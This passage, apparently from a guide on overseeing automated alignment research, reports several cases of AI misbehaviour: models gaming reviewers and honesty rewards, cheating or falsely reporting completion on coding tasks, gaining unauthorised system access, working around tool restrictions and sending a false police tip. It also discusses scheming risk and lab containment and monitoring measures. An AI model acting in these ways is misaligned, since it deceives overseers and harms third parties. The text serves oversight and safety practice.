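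The two papers can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good work, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have given similar verdicts. The comparison of Claude Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Astra suggested that a reviewer's leniency can also vary with who wrote the paper.

Training against a reviewer can also teach a model to write for that reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview began to write notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. Disclaimers in a research report may therefore be an attempt to satisfy a reviewer, and when a report is full of them, the team should still check whether its main claim is too strong.

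Human peer review is a weak standard for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

### The argument that reviewers could miss the most important errors

The counts so far include only faults that somebody found. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that undetected faults could lead a laboratory to release a dangerous model in the belief that it is safe, even if its agents have no hidden aims and it reviews their work carefully. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this is.

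It assumes that automated alignment research has to produce an overall safety assessment of the next model, meaning an estimate of the probability that the model is scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own). The estimate must be both accurate and low. One objection is that laboratories don't currently decide this way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before frontier training continues, but describes rigorous safety cases as an aspiration. Laboratories also contain and monitor their models, which can limit the damage from a wrong assessment. Still, anyone who releases a model has judged the risk acceptable, even if they didn't write down a probability.

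The paper then argues that the assessment depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge badly. One such task is deciding what a sycophancy score implies about conversations with real users.

Much research can be checked without a reviewer having to find the argument convincing. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Ding and colleagues likewise regard formal proof as the clearest case in which the checker, not the model's own judgement, determines whether a result is accepted. People still need to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

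This argument applies only partly to experiments with measurable results. A separate scorer can establish that a method raised a score on hidden questions, but someone has to decide whether those questions matter. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and where each falls short. The argument therefore applies only to the steps between a measurement and a conclusion about the model, but the decision to release the model also depends on those steps.

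According to this argument, agents working on those tasks will make errors that reviewers don't detect. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a test file "scheming_test.py". Agents produce more work than people can read carefully, and future work may use arguments that people can't follow.

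The 2026 studies support only part of this. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples, according to the system cards the paper cites. The paper concedes that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Agents' work is also easier to inspect than people's in one respect, because a team can record every step and rerun the work. But a study can count only the errors its reviewers recognised, so it can't show how many convincing ones they missed.

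Suppose a team gives a 20% chance that a model is scheming. Agents then write ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, with no shared weakness, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%.

Now suppose all ten depend on one theory of how models behave. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would produce exactly the same results as an honest one. The odds of scheming become

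(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 2¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 0.025

which is a probability of about 2.5%, roughly 100 times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change it. Every paper could be sound and the team would still be far too confident.

Human research has the same weakness, and a team can reduce it by using different methods, models and groups of researchers. Engineers already map which pieces of evidence depend on one another. Relying on a few strong experiments instead of a hundred papers would also make the dependence easier to follow, although someone would have to judge which experiments are strong. These remedies work for shared assumptions that the team knows about.

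The last premise is that alignment researchers can't rely on later experience to correct an error, because the error may lead them to release a dangerous model first. This is too strong for ordinary experiments. If a method for reducing sycophancy fails, users may suffer for some weeks, but the team can retrain the model. A limited internal release can also reveal faults before a public one. The premise is more plausible for a model that is capable of serious harm and behaves well until release, so the argument supports caution about releasing such a model more strongly than caution about a single result like the 63.2.

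### What people have time to read

At ten seconds per step, reading 300 trajectories of 800 steps would take one person 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. A team therefore has to choose what people will read. Several incidents from 2026 show what can go wrong.

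Anthropic trains models partly in *environments*, simulated tasks that reward success. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to rule on each one that the automated monitors flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training. Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

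Reviewers can easily fall into the habit of dismissing warnings when faults are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 code changes are faulty. A monitor that flags nine of the ten, and 5% of the sound changes, will raise about 59 warnings. A reviewer who dismisses all of them will be right about 85% of the time but will let all nine flagged faults through.

A search can also miss relevant records. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of relevant ones, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident that had been on record since January.

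Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Automated review lets a few people concentrate on the worst cases, but they depend on the first scan, which removed about 98% of the transcripts.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that in July Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved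 murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

These were containment failures, not research errors, but a research log is just as useless if nobody reads it. A trajectory may clearly show that an agent chose configuration 17 based on its score on the final questions. If the team doesn't read the trajectory until two months later, they may have already used that method to train the next model.

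### What the laboratories say they do now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed computing environments. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. At public release, OpenAI adds further protection against misuse and misalignment. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

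OpenAI trains its models offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is designed to stop the models if it fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem, which was the main delay in the Philadelphia case.

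Before the July incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run. It has since added a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious. If a model tries to escape a test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company is also tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. It suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations after the cases it reported in October.

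The Fermat project shows how Anthropic oversees a team of 1,000 agents, which is too many for any person to check action by action. Each agent worked in its own closed environment without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed every action offline.

Most of these measures are meant to stop agents from damaging computer systems. They might not detect a refactor that halved the training conversations, because editing a data loader is a permitted action. Anthropic's automated review of infrastructure code comes closer to detecting such errors, as does the code monitor in its August study of automated researchers. A laboratory can contain its agents very well and still publish a wrong result, so it needs separate reviewers for the research.

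### Decisions for a named person

Agents can choose settings, fix crashes and decide which rough experiment to run next. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did nearly all of their engineering without help. They struggled to judge whether an experiment answered the question and when to abandon an approach, so those are better decisions for a person. In the sycophancy project, one named researcher should be responsible for each of these:

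| Decision | What the researcher should look at first |
| --- | --- |
| What the test is supposed to measure | A sample of questions and replies, including cases in which the user is right |
| Any change to the marking program, the ledger or the hidden questions | The exact change and the marks it alters |
| Dismissing a reviewer's warning | The evidence behind the warning, with a written reason for rejecting it |
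| Abandoning or continuing a line of work | The failed experiments and whether they could have detected an effect |
| The wording of the main conclusion | The summary of all runs and the strongest criticism |
| Training the next model by the new method | The confirmation runs and an independent review |

The record of an approval should state who gave it, which version they saw and why they approved it. When a group approves, each member can assume that somebody else read the code. Naming one person helps little, however, if that person has 40 approvals to give in one morning. They need enough time to read the evidence and the authority to delay the project.

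The researcher should also write down a provisional judgement before reading the AI reviews. Otherwise the reviews will influence the researcher's verdict, probably introducing some of the same errors, and agreement between the two will be weak evidence that they are correct.

### Choosing what to read closely

The project's ledger has 56 runs. Once a person has read the logs of the six runs of configuration 17 and the six excluded runs, 44 remain. If four of those have a serious fault, a random sample of ten has a 66% chance of including at least one of them, and a random sample of 19 has a 91% chance.

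For a large collection of trajectories, the number to read depends on how common the fault is:

number to read = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f × d)

Here f is the share of trajectories with the fault and d is the chance that the reader recognises it. The formula gives the number of trajectories to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If 5% of trajectories have the fault and the reader never misses it, 59 are enough. If the reader misses 20% of cases, the number rises to 74. If only 1% of trajectories have the fault, even a reader who never misses it would need to read about 300. Random reading is therefore a poor way to find rare problems, and most of them have to be found by targeted search.

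The team should draw its sample from the run ledger, not from a list that the agents or the AI reviewer supply.

A reviewer of a long trajectory can start at the points where a mistake would matter most: where the agent first sees a score, makes any edit to the data or grading code, decides to drop a run, or writes the first draft of its conclusion. Reading outwards from these points takes much less time than reading from the beginning.

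The sample that a person checks must include some work that the AI reviewer passed. A person who reads only the warnings will learn how often the reviewer raises false alarms, but not what it misses. If the person finds a fault in a run that the reviewer passed, the team should search every other run for the same fault before relying on that reviewer again.
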